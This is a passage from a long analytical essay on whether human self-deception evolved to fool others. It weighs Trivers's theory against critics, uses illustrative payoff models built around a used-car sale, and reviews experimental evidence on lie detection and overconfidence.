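The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised a related objection in his commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article. A lie lasts longer if the liar keeps it consistent, and self-deceivers may lose the ability to do this. Suppose Ben tells the buyer that the gearbox has always been fine, but a month earlier he complained to the dealer who sold him the car that the gearbox was faulty from the start. Each story suited him when he told it, and he may have believed both. If the buyer and the dealer talk, they will discover the contradiction. Alice would have known that the two stories conflicted and could have chosen one story to tell both people.

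Trivers had argued nearly the reverse, that liars struggle to keep a false story straight and that believing it removes the effort. Which of them is right depends on how stable the false belief is. If Ben keeps believing one version, he can repeat it more easily than Alice can, because he has no second version to suppress. If his beliefs shift to whatever he wants to be true at the moment, he will contradict himself without noticing. The biased search and selective memory that von Hippel and Trivers describe could produce either pattern. But even a stable belief only makes Ben consistent with himself, and in Levine's theory listeners usually learn more from a conflict with known facts than from a contradiction within the story.

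David Dunning objected that self-deception would have evolved when humans probably lived in small, stable groups. Members of these groups would have had years to compare what people claimed about themselves with what they did. A man who overrated his hunting might impress a stranger, but he would be less likely to convince neighbours who had seen what he brought home.

Research on groups gives Dunning some support. In 1998 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus followed discussion groups over seven weeks. People who overrated themselves made a good impression at the first meeting, but by the end the other members rated them negatively. Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported in 2006 that people in face-to-face groups judged their own standing quite accurately, and that the few who overestimated it were less well accepted. If anything, the point should be stronger for a human band, whose members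 would have known each other far longer and had more opportunity to notice an exaggeration.

However, exaggeration does not always lower people's standing in a stable group. Scientific American describes a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular over time, although their classmates could presumably watch them play. Overconfidence about intelligence did not have this effect, perhaps because the boys cared more about sport. The study does not show that the overconfident boys deceived anyone, because classmates may like a confident boy even when they know how athletic he really is.

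Von Hippel and Trivers can reply to both Mercier and Dunning that people seldom convince themselves of something that everyone around them can see is false. They exaggerate a little, as in the experiment where people preferred a photograph of themselves made 20% more attractive. A hunter of average skill who thinks he is slightly above average will rarely see evidence that he is wrong, because his neighbours cannot measure skill exactly and luck affects every hunt.

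This is a good answer to the objection that facts would quickly expose self-deceivers, but it makes the theory depend more on cues. A hunter who knows he is average can make the same modest boast, and his neighbours will find it just as hard to disprove. Believing the boast helps him only if they could otherwise tell from his manner that he was lying, or if conviction makes him more persuasive for some other reason.

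## How much detection it takes for self-deception to pay

The detection gap the hunter needs to benefit from believing his own boast depends on what he gains from the boast, what he would lose if exposed, and how much harm the false belief does. The small payoff model below makes this exact, but its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of payoffs that people or their ancestors have faced.

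### The payoffs

In the earlier example, Alice knows her gearbox is failing, and Ben has deceived himself about his. A seller who says the gearbox is fine gains b, perhaps a higher price, if the buyer believes it. If the buyer catches the false claim, the seller loses c, perhaps through a ruined reputation or a beating. Catching the claim means rejecting it as false, whether because of the seller's manner or after a look at the gearbox. A seller who admits the fault earns 0.

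Buyers catch Alice with probability p_L. On average she earns

b − (b + c)p_L

because whenever a buyer catches her, she misses the gain and also pays the penalty. Buyers catch Ben with probability p_S. He also pays k, the cost of holding a false belief, such as a repair that becomes expensive because he put it off. He earns

b − k − (b + c)p_S

Comparing these payoffs with each other and with 0 gives three results:

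- Conscious lying beats honesty only if p_L is below b/(b + c).
- Self-deception beats conscious lying only if the detection gap, p_L − p_S, exceeds k/(b + c).
- Self-deception beats honesty only if p_S is below (b − k)/(b + c).

Selection would favour self-deception only where Ben does better than both Alice and the seller who admits the fault. A wide detection gap is therefore not enough if buyers also catch Ben very often.

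Suppose a liar loses three times as much when caught as a successful lie earns (b = 1, c = 3). Conscious lying then pays as long as buyers catch fewer than one liar in four. If they catch Alice 20% of the time and Ben 12%, Alice earns 0.20 on average and Ben earns 0.52 − k. Ben does better if his false belief reduces his earnings by less than 0.32, or about a third of what a successful lie earns.

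Now suppose that buyers become better at catching Alice. What happens to Ben depends on how they do it.

| Buyers | p_L | p_S | Admitting the fault | Conscious lying | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 − k |
| Read cues better | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.52 − k |
| Check more facts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 − k |

If buyers get better at reading cues, Alice does worse by lying than she would by being honest. Ben is unaffected, and still does better than an honest seller if his belief costs him less than 0.52. This is the arms race Trivers described, in which better cue reading favours self-deception over lying. If buyers instead check the facts by having more gearboxes inspected, they catch Alice and Ben equally often, and both do worse than an honest seller.

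The second row of the table assumes that people who are better at reading cues learn nothing more about Ben. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec objected in *Protesting too much* (2011) that von Hippel and Trivers had ignored whether self-deceptive speech is credible. They pointed out that observers often notice a gap between what self-deceivers say and what they truly believe.

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes how such a gap can arise. It distinguishes a deep belief, which drives a person's actions and is largely hidden from them, from the belief they state and the belief they experience afterwards. Someone attempts self-deception by stating something that does not match the deep belief. The attempt succeeds if the experienced belief comes to match the statement. It misfires if the person discounts their own words, and they then feel less emotion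 than the words would suggest. In that case Ben would insist that the gearbox is fine without feeling much confidence in it. Buyers might catch him nearly as often as they catch Alice, and he would bear the harm of a false belief that hardly protects him.

### How small a gap can be enough

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether self-deception benefits the deceiver. Buyers who had every gearbox inspected would separate lies from truths with 100% accuracy, yet the gap between Alice and Ben would be zero. Accuracy can also be very low while the gap is wide enough for self-deception to help. Suppose that a successful false claim still gains the speaker 1 but a speaker who is caught loses 40, perhaps because the group drives out anyone it catches. Listeners catch 2% of conscious liars and 1% of self-deceivers. A conscious liar then gains 0.18 on average and a self-deceiver gains 0.59 − k,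 so self-deception is better if k, the harm from holding the false belief, is less than 0.41. If these listeners also disbelieved 1% of truths, they would be right 50.5% of the time in a standard experiment, which would be very hard to tell from guessing.

Harsher penalties do not help self-deceivers indefinitely, because they also make honesty more attractive. Starting from a low penalty, each increase makes the detection gap more valuable. But once the penalty is so high that conscious lying no longer pays, Ben's competition is the honest seller, who never pays it. Self-deception can therefore bear the highest cost at the penalty where lying just breaks even. At that point k has to be below

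b(1 − p_S/p_L)

With detection rates of 20% and 12%, self-deception is worthwhile only if the harm from the false belief is at most 40% of b, whatever the penalty. With 47% and 39%, the rates at which laboratory judges disbelieve lies and truths, the limit falls to 17%. It falls because the same eight-point reduction removes only about a sixth of the liar's risk of detection, compared with two fifths at the lower rates.

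Those laboratory rates are probably a bad measure of exposure, because a listener who doubts a claim will often just ignore it. If Alice loses the sale but suffers nothing else, then c is 0, and an eight-point gap makes self-deception better than lying only if the harm from the false belief is less than 8% of b. The critics' case is strongest when listeners are often doubtful but seldom punish anyone, and weaker when exposure is rare and disastrous. Lie-detection experiments cannot show which of these situations was more common in human evolution, and they do not measure k.

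### Repeating a claim and choosing when to make it

A self-deceiver may be able to use one false belief many times. If Ben makes the same claim to n listeners who judge it separately, and the belief costs him k in total, self-deception beats lying when

n(b + c)(p_L − p_S) > k

With b = 1 and c = 3, a gap of one percentage point is worth only 0.04 per claim. A belief that does 0.32 of harm in total would still produce a net gain from the ninth claim onwards. This makes self-deception more plausible for beliefs that people use all the time, such as a high opinion of their own ability, than for a belief about one gearbox. However, beliefs used that often may also keep doing harm, in which case k grows with n.

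Alice can also choose whom to lie to, an advantage that the basic model leaves out. Suppose half the buyers are careful and would catch her 50% of the time, while the rest would catch her 10% of the time. If she lies to everyone, she loses 0.20 per buyer on average. If she can recognise the careful buyers and admits the fault to them, she earns an average of 0.60 from each of the others, or 0.30 per buyer overall.

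Ben sees no reason to treat careful buyers differently. Even if each group catches him eight points less often than it catches Alice, he averages only 0.12 − k. That is better than Alice would do by lying to everyone, but worse than she would do by choosing her buyers. The difference in detection therefore has to make up for both Ben's inability to choose and his bad decisions about the car. Self-deception should work best where a deceiver can't predict who will check, and so would gain little from knowing the truth.

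### When self-deception pays without a detection gap

Two other benefits could make up for a missing gap. Listeners may punish a sincere person more mildly, so that exposure costs Ben only c′ instead of c. Ben may also save mental effort, worth m, because he has no truth to hold back while he talks. His advantage over Alice is then

(b + c)(p_L − p_S) + (c − c′)p_S + m − k

If buyers catch both equally often, the first term is zero, but the sum can still be positive. The second term also grows with p_S, since leniency is worth more to someone who gets caught often.

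This qualifies the result about facts. In the example where buyers check more gearboxes and catch both sellers 30% of the time, Alice still loses 0.20. But if exposure costs Ben 1.5 instead of 3 and he saves 0.05 in effort, he earns 0.30 − k, so self-deception beats honesty as long as the false belief costs less than 0.30. If buyers caught him more than 42% of the time, he would lose money even with a costless belief, and honesty would again be the best strategy.

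So fact-based detection reliably favours honesty only if exposure harms a self-deceiver nearly as much as it harms a liar. But listeners can treat Ben more leniently only if they can tell him from Alice once the facts are out. Otherwise, Alice will plead ignorance too and get the same mild treatment.

### Published models of self-deception

Most formal models of the theory are about animals competing for a resource. In *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game*, Byrne and Kurland (2001) used the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights for it or gives way. They used it to compare Trivers's view with that of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who had argued that self-deception does more harm than good.

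Each animal in their model has a hunger module, which assesses the benefit of competing, and a fear module, which assesses the cost. These assessments can conflict over whether to fight. Before deciding, the animals display to each other and update their beliefs. Different types of animal resolve the conflict in different ways. For some types this involves self-deception, which may alter their beliefs before or after the display.

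The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself. This partly answers Ramachandran by describing a case where the benefits exceed the costs, though it cannot show that they do so in people. Byrne and Kurland also examined how far the result depended on the animals' cognitive resolution and on how strongly displays influenced an opponent's beliefs, since a confident display gains nothing if rivals ignore it.

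In *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, Ramirez and Marshall (2015) presented what they described as the first model designed to investigate Trivers's proposal. They were responding to critics who had argued that an animal that exaggerates its strength will eventually meet an opponent who calls its bluff, and that the resulting injury could outweigh the gains from all its earlier successes.

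In the model, an owner and a challenger contest a resource. If they fight, both are harmed and the stronger one wins. Each animal has one bias that distorts its view of its own strength and another that distorts the strength it displays. An animal whose two biases are equal believes its own display, as Ben does. If they differ, it displays a strength it does not believe it has, as Alice does. Each animal perceives the other's displayed strength with some error, and fights if its estimated chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the resource, exceeds the harm from fighting.

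Ramirez and Marshall modeled deception as reducing an animal's fitness in two ways. Larger exaggerations reduce fitness more, and conscious deception separately reduces it in proportion to the difference between what the animal displays and what it believes. The researchers let populations of 500 simulated animals evolve for 5,000 generations.

When conscious deception carried no extra cost, owners' displays and beliefs generally evolved to differ, except where the resource was worth about 2 to 2.5 times the cost of a fight. With the extra cost, displays and beliefs tended to converge as the resource became more valuable and as the animals perceived each other less accurately, and they became almost equal when both value and error were high enough. Conscious deceivers could still persist where the animals perceived each other accurately and the resource was worth far more than the cost of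 a fight.

A match between display and belief could also mean that the animals had stopped deceiving anyone. To rule this out, Ramirez and Marshall ran simulations in which the animals could not exaggerate to others. Biased views of their own strength could still benefit the animals by compensating for errors in how they made decisions. In a simpler version of the model, for example, owners faced challengers who always fought. When the resource was worth four times the cost of a fight, an owner would fight even if it estimated its chance of winning at only 25%, so it entered many fights it was bound to lose. Underestimating its own strength kept it out of some of them. But the biases were generally larger when animals could deceive each other and were penalized for doing so consciously, if the resource was valuable enough and perception poor enough.

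Their model improves on the car example by letting k vary. An animal that overrates itself is harmed when it enters fights it loses, so the harm depends on what is at stake and how much the animal can see. Poor perception may favour self-deception because an accurate view of one's own strength is less useful without an accurate view of the opponent's.

The simulations provide less support for the third premise, that people read cues well enough to put liars at a disadvantage. They include no probability that an opponent detects a lie, and animals incur a penalty for conscious deception whether or not anyone notices. In the car example, this means self-deceivers gain from m alone. Ramirez and Marshall justified the penalty by the effort it takes to suppress blushing, blinking and other signs that would reveal the deception. But this effort is worth making only if others can read the signs,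 and research on lie detection gives reason to doubt that they can. The simulations show that self-deception can evolve if the penalty for conscious deception is large enough, but they don't establish whether it is.

*A sheep in wolf's clothing*, Zareyan's 2018 thesis, does model detection. It represents self-deception only indirectly, through "deep" deceivers, whose demanding disguise extends over several signals and cues at once. A self-deceiver resembles them because sincere belief can affect voice, face and words together. Deep deceivers were most common when mistakes did listeners a lot of harm and shallower deception was easy to detect. If the same holds for people, self-deceivers should be most common where ordinary lies are easy to spot. The poor detection of lies between strangers would then count against the theory more than it does in a model with a built-in penalty.

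Detection rates can also change over time, since selection acts on listeners as well as speakers. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that an arms race between reading others and manipulating them may end in a standoff, but one ability can also gain an advantage over the other. The car example holds detection rates fixed, so it shows which strategy does better at given rates but not where the rates will settle.

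### How visible a good motive must be

The cues that can expose liars may also benefit people with good motives. The economist Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that although a blush may reveal a lie, a reputation for blushing is very useful where people need to trust each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, showed that this benefit depends heavily on whether people can see each other's preferences. In their model, preferences determine what people do, while separate payoffs determine how well they reproduce. If preferences are visible, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that is as good for the players jointly as the game allows. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could raise their own payoff by acting differently. Mutual cheating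 can then persist even when everyone would do better by cooperating, because a real wish to cooperate brings no advantage if nobody can see it.

A trust game in Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, helps show how visible the motive has to be. One player can keep €3 or hand it to a partner, which doubles it to €6. A trustworthy partner returns €4 and keeps €2, so both gain, but a selfish partner keeps all €6. Suppose players handed the money to 61% of trustworthy partners and 53% of selfish ones, the rates at which laboratory judges believe truths and lies. Trustworthy partners would earn €1.22 on average and selfish ones €3.18. Being trustworthy would pay only if it made players more than three times as likely to hand over the money. Akdeniz and van Veelen are right that commitment can evolve even if people sometimes fail to detect it, but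 slight visibility is not enough when cheating earns this much more.

Occasional clear evidence of a person's motives can matter more than constant weak evidence. Dekel and colleagues found that strict equilibria, in which anyone who acted differently would do worse, can become unstable even if people only occasionally get a signal that fully reveals another's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, later showed that these equilibria remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often people receive it. A speaker's manner is closer to Pardo's case, because listeners can nearly always observe it but learn very little from it.

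In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model how the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. More sophisticated individuals can sometimes hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated ones, but the extra sophistication reduces their fitness. For a broad class of games, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the fitness lost to sophistication divided by the chance that the deception succeeds. If sophistication reduces fitness by 0.1 and deceives others half the time, the effective cost is 0.2, and a cheat who can gain more than that will undermine cooperation. If it deceives them every time, the effective cost falls to 0.1, so smaller gains are enough to undermine cooperation.

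## Whether poor detection counts against the theory

The payoff calculations depend on detection rates, which researchers have measured only in people alive today. Selection acts over many generations, so the rates that matter most for Trivers's theory are those of the past. His defenders can argue that if listeners once caught many liars, selection would have favoured people who were hard to catch, and their descendants would be hard to catch now. An accuracy of 54% could then be a result of strong selection pressure on liars, and would not show that the pressure was always weak.

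### The arms-race reply

The idea behind this reply is sound. Wolves fail in most of their hunts, but deer are fast partly because wolves caught the slow ones. Similarly, listeners may fail to detect most liars because earlier listeners caught and punished the ones who were easy to read.

Trivers himself expects cheats to keep their advantage over the honest, "while detection of deception plays catch-up". That fits the 54% figure well, but it doesn't help him argue that self-deception evolved to deceive others, because a liar who can keep fooling his listeners while knowing the truth has no reason to deceive himself.

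A larger difficulty is that nearly all the liars in lie-detection experiments know they are lying. They know which picture they saw or whether they took the money, yet judges can hardly tell. If our ancestors were hard to catch because they deceived themselves, people who lie without self-deception should be easy to catch. An arms race may well have produced good liars, but they seem to have become good at conscious lying, perhaps by staying calm and suppressing the signs that listeners expect. As people get better at this, they have less need to deceive themselves.

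A defender might answer that listeners were once better at detecting lies and have lost the skill. Suppose self-deception spread until nearly everyone who made a false claim believed it. Listeners would then rarely meet a conscious liar, so they would gain little from being able to detect one, and selection would stop maintaining the ability. This would explain why people now deceive themselves readily and detect lies poorly.

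But such a state would not last. Once nobody reads the signs, Alice, who knows her gearbox is failing, can make the same claim as the self-deceived Ben and still use the truth for her own purposes. People like Alice would multiply until listeners gained from watching for the signs again. The population would either keep cycling or settle at a mixture where both kinds of deceiver do equally well. At that mixture, the advantage of being harder to catch still has to make up for the harm a false belief does.

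Strong detection in the past therefore can't substitute for a detection gap in the present unless false beliefs do almost no harm or selection hasn't had time to remove self-deception that is no longer useful. The second is possible, since people now deal with far more strangers than their ancestors did. But a defender who relies on it needs evidence of the earlier struggle other than the poor detection that the struggle is supposed to explain.

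Trivers describes such a trace for a different conflict, between mother and offspring, in Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception*. The offspring comes to produce hormones that its mother's body also makes, but at 1,000 times her level. Producing that much would be a waste if their interests agreed and the mother were leaving the decision to the offspring because it knows its own needs best. Trivers infers that the mother's body became less responsive as the offspring's signals became stronger.

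The nearest equivalent in research on lying is Hartwig and Bond's finding that judges mostly respond to the right cues, but that the cues are too weak to help much. An arms race with liars might have produced this result by adapting listeners to signs that liars have almost stopped giving. But people might also respond to the right cues because they have noticed over the years that vague stories are more often false. The lie-detection results, unlike the hormone levels, are therefore not hard to explain without a conflict.

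### What the theory would forbid

The arms-race reply also risks making the theory unfalsifiable. If good detection would show that liars needed self-deception, and poor detection shows that self-deception worked, no accuracy figure could count against Trivers. A loose definition of self-deception makes this worse, because a defender can usually find some bias that fits the theory. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen complained that Trivers's book applies the term to placebo effects, male overconfidence, falling for a con man's flattery and the false histories that societies tell about themselves.

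Both sides would do better to ask what the theory implies about differences between people than to treat average accuracy as the test. Van Leeuwen wanted the theory's defenders to work out what a self-deceiver, a liar and an honest person would each gain and lose in the same environment. His example was men's boasting in courtship. If Trivers is right, men should overrate themselves more when desirable women are present, and women should prefer men who do this to both honest men and deliberate liars. Women should also catch liars more often than self-deceivers, and retaliate less against a man who believed his own boasts. Van Leeuwen thought any of this might turn out to be true, but he found mostly anecdotes in Trivers's book.

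If the main purpose of self-deception is to hide lies, listeners must be better at catching conscious liars than self-deceivers in at least some situations where deception matters. People should also distort the evidence less when they expect no audience, or an audience that cannot read them at all. Experiments on people living now can test both predictions without settling what happened in prehistory.

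### Whether good detectors could deceive themselves

In *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, Fridland (2011) argues that the theory has a problem whether people are good or bad at detecting deception. If they are good at it, they should be able to detect it in themselves. Self-deception would then be difficult and rare, but the theory requires it to be easy and common. If they are bad at it, self-deception would be easy but unnecessary, because an ordinary lie would work.

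One reply is that people can be alert to other people's lies but careless about their own, because they only want to catch other people's. A buyer who doubts Alice will ask more questions, since he will lose money if she is lying. But if Ben admitted to himself why he postponed the service, he would have to lower his price or lie knowingly, so he doesn't look into it.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. The buyer has Alice's voice, face and story to go on, but Ben can't watch his own face. And in von Hippel and Trivers's 2011 version of the theory, Ben's mind may not contain a lie to detect. He lacks a piece of evidence, and people easily fail to notice that evidence is missing. Fridland's argument has more force against Trivers's earlier model, in which the unconscious mind stores the truth.

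The reply addresses only half of the dilemma. It explains how good detectors could still deceive themselves, but it does not show that people are good detectors. If listeners lacked only motivation, they should detect lies well when they have something to lose. The buyers in Belot and van de Ven's card game stood to lose €20 by trusting a liar, yet they did little better than guess. The other half of the dilemma is the critics' original objection that people have no reason to deceive themselves if others detect lies poorly, and it still needs an answer.

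### Experiments that vary detection

If people deceive themselves to avoid detection, they should do it more when detection is more likely. Few researchers have tested this directly. Lu and Chang (2014), in *Deceiving yourself to better deceive high-status compared to equal-status others*, varied the social status of the person whom participants had to deceive. They reasoned that low-status people have more to gain from deceiving their superiors, and that high-status people have more to lose and are therefore more motivated to detect deception. High-status people also have better access to accurate information, so they should be better at detecting deception.

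Lu and Chang measured self-deception through memory. They gave participants a reason to hide information from a target of high or equal status, tested how well they remembered it, and tested them again when they were alone. Failing to remember the information while deceiving the target but remembering it afterwards suggests that participants had temporarily hidden it from themselves. Lu and Chang concluded that people are more likely to deceive themselves when the target has high rather than equal status.

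If self-deceivers remember the truth once the deception is over, self-deception does much less harm than a lasting false belief, and even a small detection gap could make it worthwhile. Ben's self-deception is different because he never let the mechanic look, so he has no memory of a diagnosis to recover after the sale.

The experiment gives some support to Trivers, but status affects more than the chance of detection. Facing a superior can make people nervous, and nervous people may remember less until they are alone again. A superior can also punish a deceiver more severely. And Lu and Chang expect superiors to detect more deception partly because superiors have better information, which would expose a false claim whether or not the speaker believed it. A cleaner experiment would use targets of equal power who differ only in how well they read people.

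Lu and Chang also reported that people thought less about moral issues when researchers showed them fewer pictures of eyes, which were meant to suggest an audience. This fits the idea that people maintain a flattering moral self-image for others. But people can think about morality without holding a false belief, and they can feel watched without expecting anyone to notice a lie.

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tried to vary the listeners' skill. In their main experiment, published in 2019, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others in a brief meeting that they had scored among the top two in their group. The rest did not know about the meeting. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two, under a payment rule that rewarded honest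 estimates.

The contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the comparison group. Without one very pessimistic person in that group, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But a follow-up experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. The prospect of persuading someone apparently leads people to overrate themselves, even in private and when they are paid for accurate answers.

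Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether greater confidence made contestants more convincing. Each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from a set of 20. For those in the top two, 15 of the balls were black and five were red, and for everyone else it was the reverse. Since the ball's colour was sometimes misleading, luck made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. The people from the comparison group now acted as employers. They sat opposite the contestants, heard each one state in a single sentence their chance of being in the top two, and earned money for judging performance accurately.

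Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate of the contestant's chances by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the four points of confidence that contestants gained from expecting the meeting would have raised the estimate by only about 1.3 points.

When the researchers held constant the number that contestants said aloud, most of the effect remained, at 0.29 points. If two contestants both say 80%, but one believes it and the other privately thinks 60%, employers would rate the believer about six points higher. Because the two contestants say the same words, this is fairly direct evidence for the third premise, that listeners can read a speaker's manner. The six-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from less than one point to about 11. A lucky ball may also have made contestants more cheerful, in which case employers noticed their mood rather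 than their belief.

In a third of the sessions, employers first spent three minutes on a lie-detection tutorial. It told them to look for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that did not match the words, and that avoiding eye contact is an unreliable sign. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected these employers to respond more to contestants' private confidence, because they would be better at noticing those who claimed more than they believed.

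Among trained employers, however, an extra point of private confidence lowered the rating by 0.25 points, though this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Contestants who really were in the top two received ratings about 14 points higher than the others. Taken at face value, these results suggest that trained employers recognised ability and gave no credit for confidence, so self-deception would not have helped contestants.

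But the experiment can't support that conclusion. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, so the researchers could hardly separate the effects of confidence and ability. They considered the data hard to interpret and reported them only for completeness. The tutorial may also have taught little, since fidgeting, for example, is only slightly more common in lies than in truths. And because the contestants didn't know about the tutorial, the experiment could not show whether people deceive themselves more when they expect a skilled listener.

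### What a decisive test would compare

A better test could build on an experiment by Trivers, von Hippel and a colleague, described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. The researchers offered 306 people online a bonus for writing a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. Some had to present him as likable, some as unlikable, and others could say what they thought. Before writing, participants watched videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. In some sequences he began by returning a wallet and ended by punching a friend, and in others his behaviour improved. Those assigned to make him seem likable stopped sooner if they saw the good videos first. They also liked him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing.

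The experiment follows Trivers's steps from biased search to belief to persuasion. But the readers could not hear or see the writers, so the writers' belief must have made them more persuasive in some way other than by hiding nervousness. The experiment also did not compare self-deceivers with people who had seen all the videos and lied.

Researchers could add that comparison by randomly assigning people to three groups and offering everyone the same bonus for making Mark seem likable. People in the first group could stop watching whenever they liked, and some of them would resemble Ben. Those in the second would have to watch everything, so they would be lying if they praised Mark, as Alice was. The researchers would show the third group only the good videos, so its members would be like Carla, the honest seller whose mechanic missed the fault. Everyone would then make the same claim in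 the same words to listeners who could not check it. If listeners doubted the second group more than the first, that would be a detection gap.

The test would also have to vary the risk of detection. Researchers could tell some speakers that they would face an expert at spotting liars, and others that their listener would only read a transcript. If people avoid evidence to hide their lies, the speakers who expect the expert should stop watching earlier than the others.

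Testing whether self-deception helps more with skilled listeners would be hard, because training improves lie detection so little. Researchers could instead use the large differences between speakers, by first measuring how easily strangers detect each person's lies. If good liars gained as much from believing what they say as poor liars did, belief would have to help for some reason other than hiding lies.

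### Milder punishment and less effort

Von Hippel and Trivers named two other benefits of self-deception, milder punishment and less mental effort. These also depend on detection, but they don't always require listeners who can detect lies from a speaker's manner.

Milder punishment matters only after a falsehood is discovered. A buyer can learn the truth from the broken gearbox, and then has to decide whether the seller knew. If the buyer finds a mechanic's report among Alice's papers, Alice can no longer plead ignorance, but Ben has no such report because he stayed away from the mechanic. Avoiding the truth can therefore protect people who are later asked what they knew, even if nobody can read their faces, so the 54% figure has no bearing on this benefit.

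How much protection it gives depends on how others view the avoidance. A buyer who learns that Ben postponed the service may see this as bad faith, and some courts treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. A seller could also get most of this protection without deceiving himself. If he suspects a fault and never has it checked, there is no report of it, even if he remains pessimistic about the car. The prospect of milder punishment therefore explains why people avoid bad news better than it explains why they come to believe good news.

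Jian and colleagues (2019) report in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* that self-deception reduces mental effort, and they connect this with impaired memory.

This benefit depends on listeners who might catch Alice lying, or at least on her fear that they might. She makes an effort when she lies only because a slip could give her away. If buyers never noticed anything, she could say the gearbox was fine and think about something else. If liars merely overestimate the danger, selection could save them the effort by making them worry less, without giving them false beliefs.

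Self-deception probably spares a liar little mental effort, since the usual signs of such effort are hardly more common in lies than in truths. Being able to relax during one conversation doesn't make up for the risk of driving a car with a fault one doesn't know about.

### Benefits without an audience

Self-deception might also help people when nobody else is involved. The psychologist Louisa Egan suggested in another commentary on the 2011 article that it may have evolved for its value to the individual rather than as a means of deceiving others. If so, it would not require anyone to deceive or anyone trying to detect lies, and the 54% figure would be irrelevant to it. Trivers had considered the case of a solitary organism in 2000 and thought the prospects for self-deception "difficult, if not hopeless".

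Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, objected to explanations of this kind. If people benefit from acting more boldly, he argued, selection should change their rule for deciding when to act and leave their beliefs about the world accurate.

Suppose a hunter is deciding whether to chase a deer. Catching it would gain him 10 and the chase would lose him 3, so he sets out when he thinks his chance is above 30%. But each chase also gives him practice worth 1, which he ignores, so he would do better to set out whenever his chance is above 20%. Selection could correct this by making him overestimate every chance by ten percentage points. It could equally well make him keener to hunt, so that he estimates his chances accurately but sets out whenever they are above 20%. Both hunters would go on the same chases. But the one who overestimates his chances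 would also store too little food for the winter, because he would expect to catch more deer than he does.

Pinker concluded that self-deception is adaptive only when there is an audience that can detect deception. He was defending Trivers's central idea, but his conclusion makes the evidence on lie detection even more important, because if audiences cannot detect deception, his argument allows no private benefit that could explain self-deception instead.

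McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, had already argued that some false beliefs could be adaptive in themselves, and that acting as if they were true would not bring the same benefit. They considered a range of candidates and found that only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, met their criteria. This answers Pinker only if the belief has an effect that a change in the decision rule could not produce, perhaps a direct effect on the person's health or mood.

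The two-year study of Australian schoolboys tested for such private benefits. According to Scientific American, overconfidence about athletic ability or intelligence predicted neither better mental health nor better athletic or academic performance. Overconfidence about athletic ability did predict popularity, the only benefit found. This is only one study of teenagers, and it observed existing differences between boys instead of creating them. Even so, it supports Trivers over Egan on whether the benefits come from other people. It doesn't show that the boys became popular by avoiding detection.

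### Self-deception as a by-product

Self-deception may not have evolved for any purpose. Mercier, who had objected that self-deceivers contradict themselves, argued that the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe are by-products of other mental mechanisms. One is people's tendency, when they reason, to look for support for what they already think. Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber believe that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, where this tendency is useful. On this view, Ben would prepare to sell his car by collecting reasons why it is a good one, and convince himself as a side effect.

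This explanation only requires listeners to be more easily persuaded by good reasons than by bad ones, not to be able to detect lies. Mercier also told Scientific American that the concept of self-deception is misleading, since no part of the mind deliberately fools another, and that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

Van Leeuwen (2007), in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, argues that the capacity for self-deception is a side effect of mental traits that are themselves rational. This account does not need an audience. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space between two neighbouring arches, which builders get whether they want it or not. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for traits that exist only as side effects of others.

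Self-deception could be a by-product of useful habits. People attend selectively because nobody can examine everything, and they don't reconsider every settled belief whenever a doubt arises because that would be wasteful. A person with both habits can easily overlook an unwelcome fact. Natural selection would keep the habits, and self-deception with them, as long as they did more good than harm. This explanation is less convincing for self-deception that does serious damage, unless selection could not remove it without losing something more valuable.

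Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants became more confident when they learned that they would have to persuade someone. The view that self-deception is a general side effect of selective attention does not predict this unless it also explains why wanting to persuade someone directs attention. Mercier's account predicts it easily, because the contestants had a reason to start collecting arguments for their own ability. But his account does not predict that people will become more confident before a listener skilled at spotting lies than before an unskilled one, so comparing the two situations would distinguish his explanation from Trivers's.

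### Not caring about the truth

Dunning suggested that people can also deceive others without showing signs of lying by not caring whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit. Suppose a fourth seller, Dan, has never wondered about his gearbox. He tells buyers it is fine because that is what they want to hear, and he would say the same about any car. Dan is not lying, because he doesn't believe the claim is false. He hasn't deceived himself either, because he has no belief about the gearbox and hasn't distorted any evidence.

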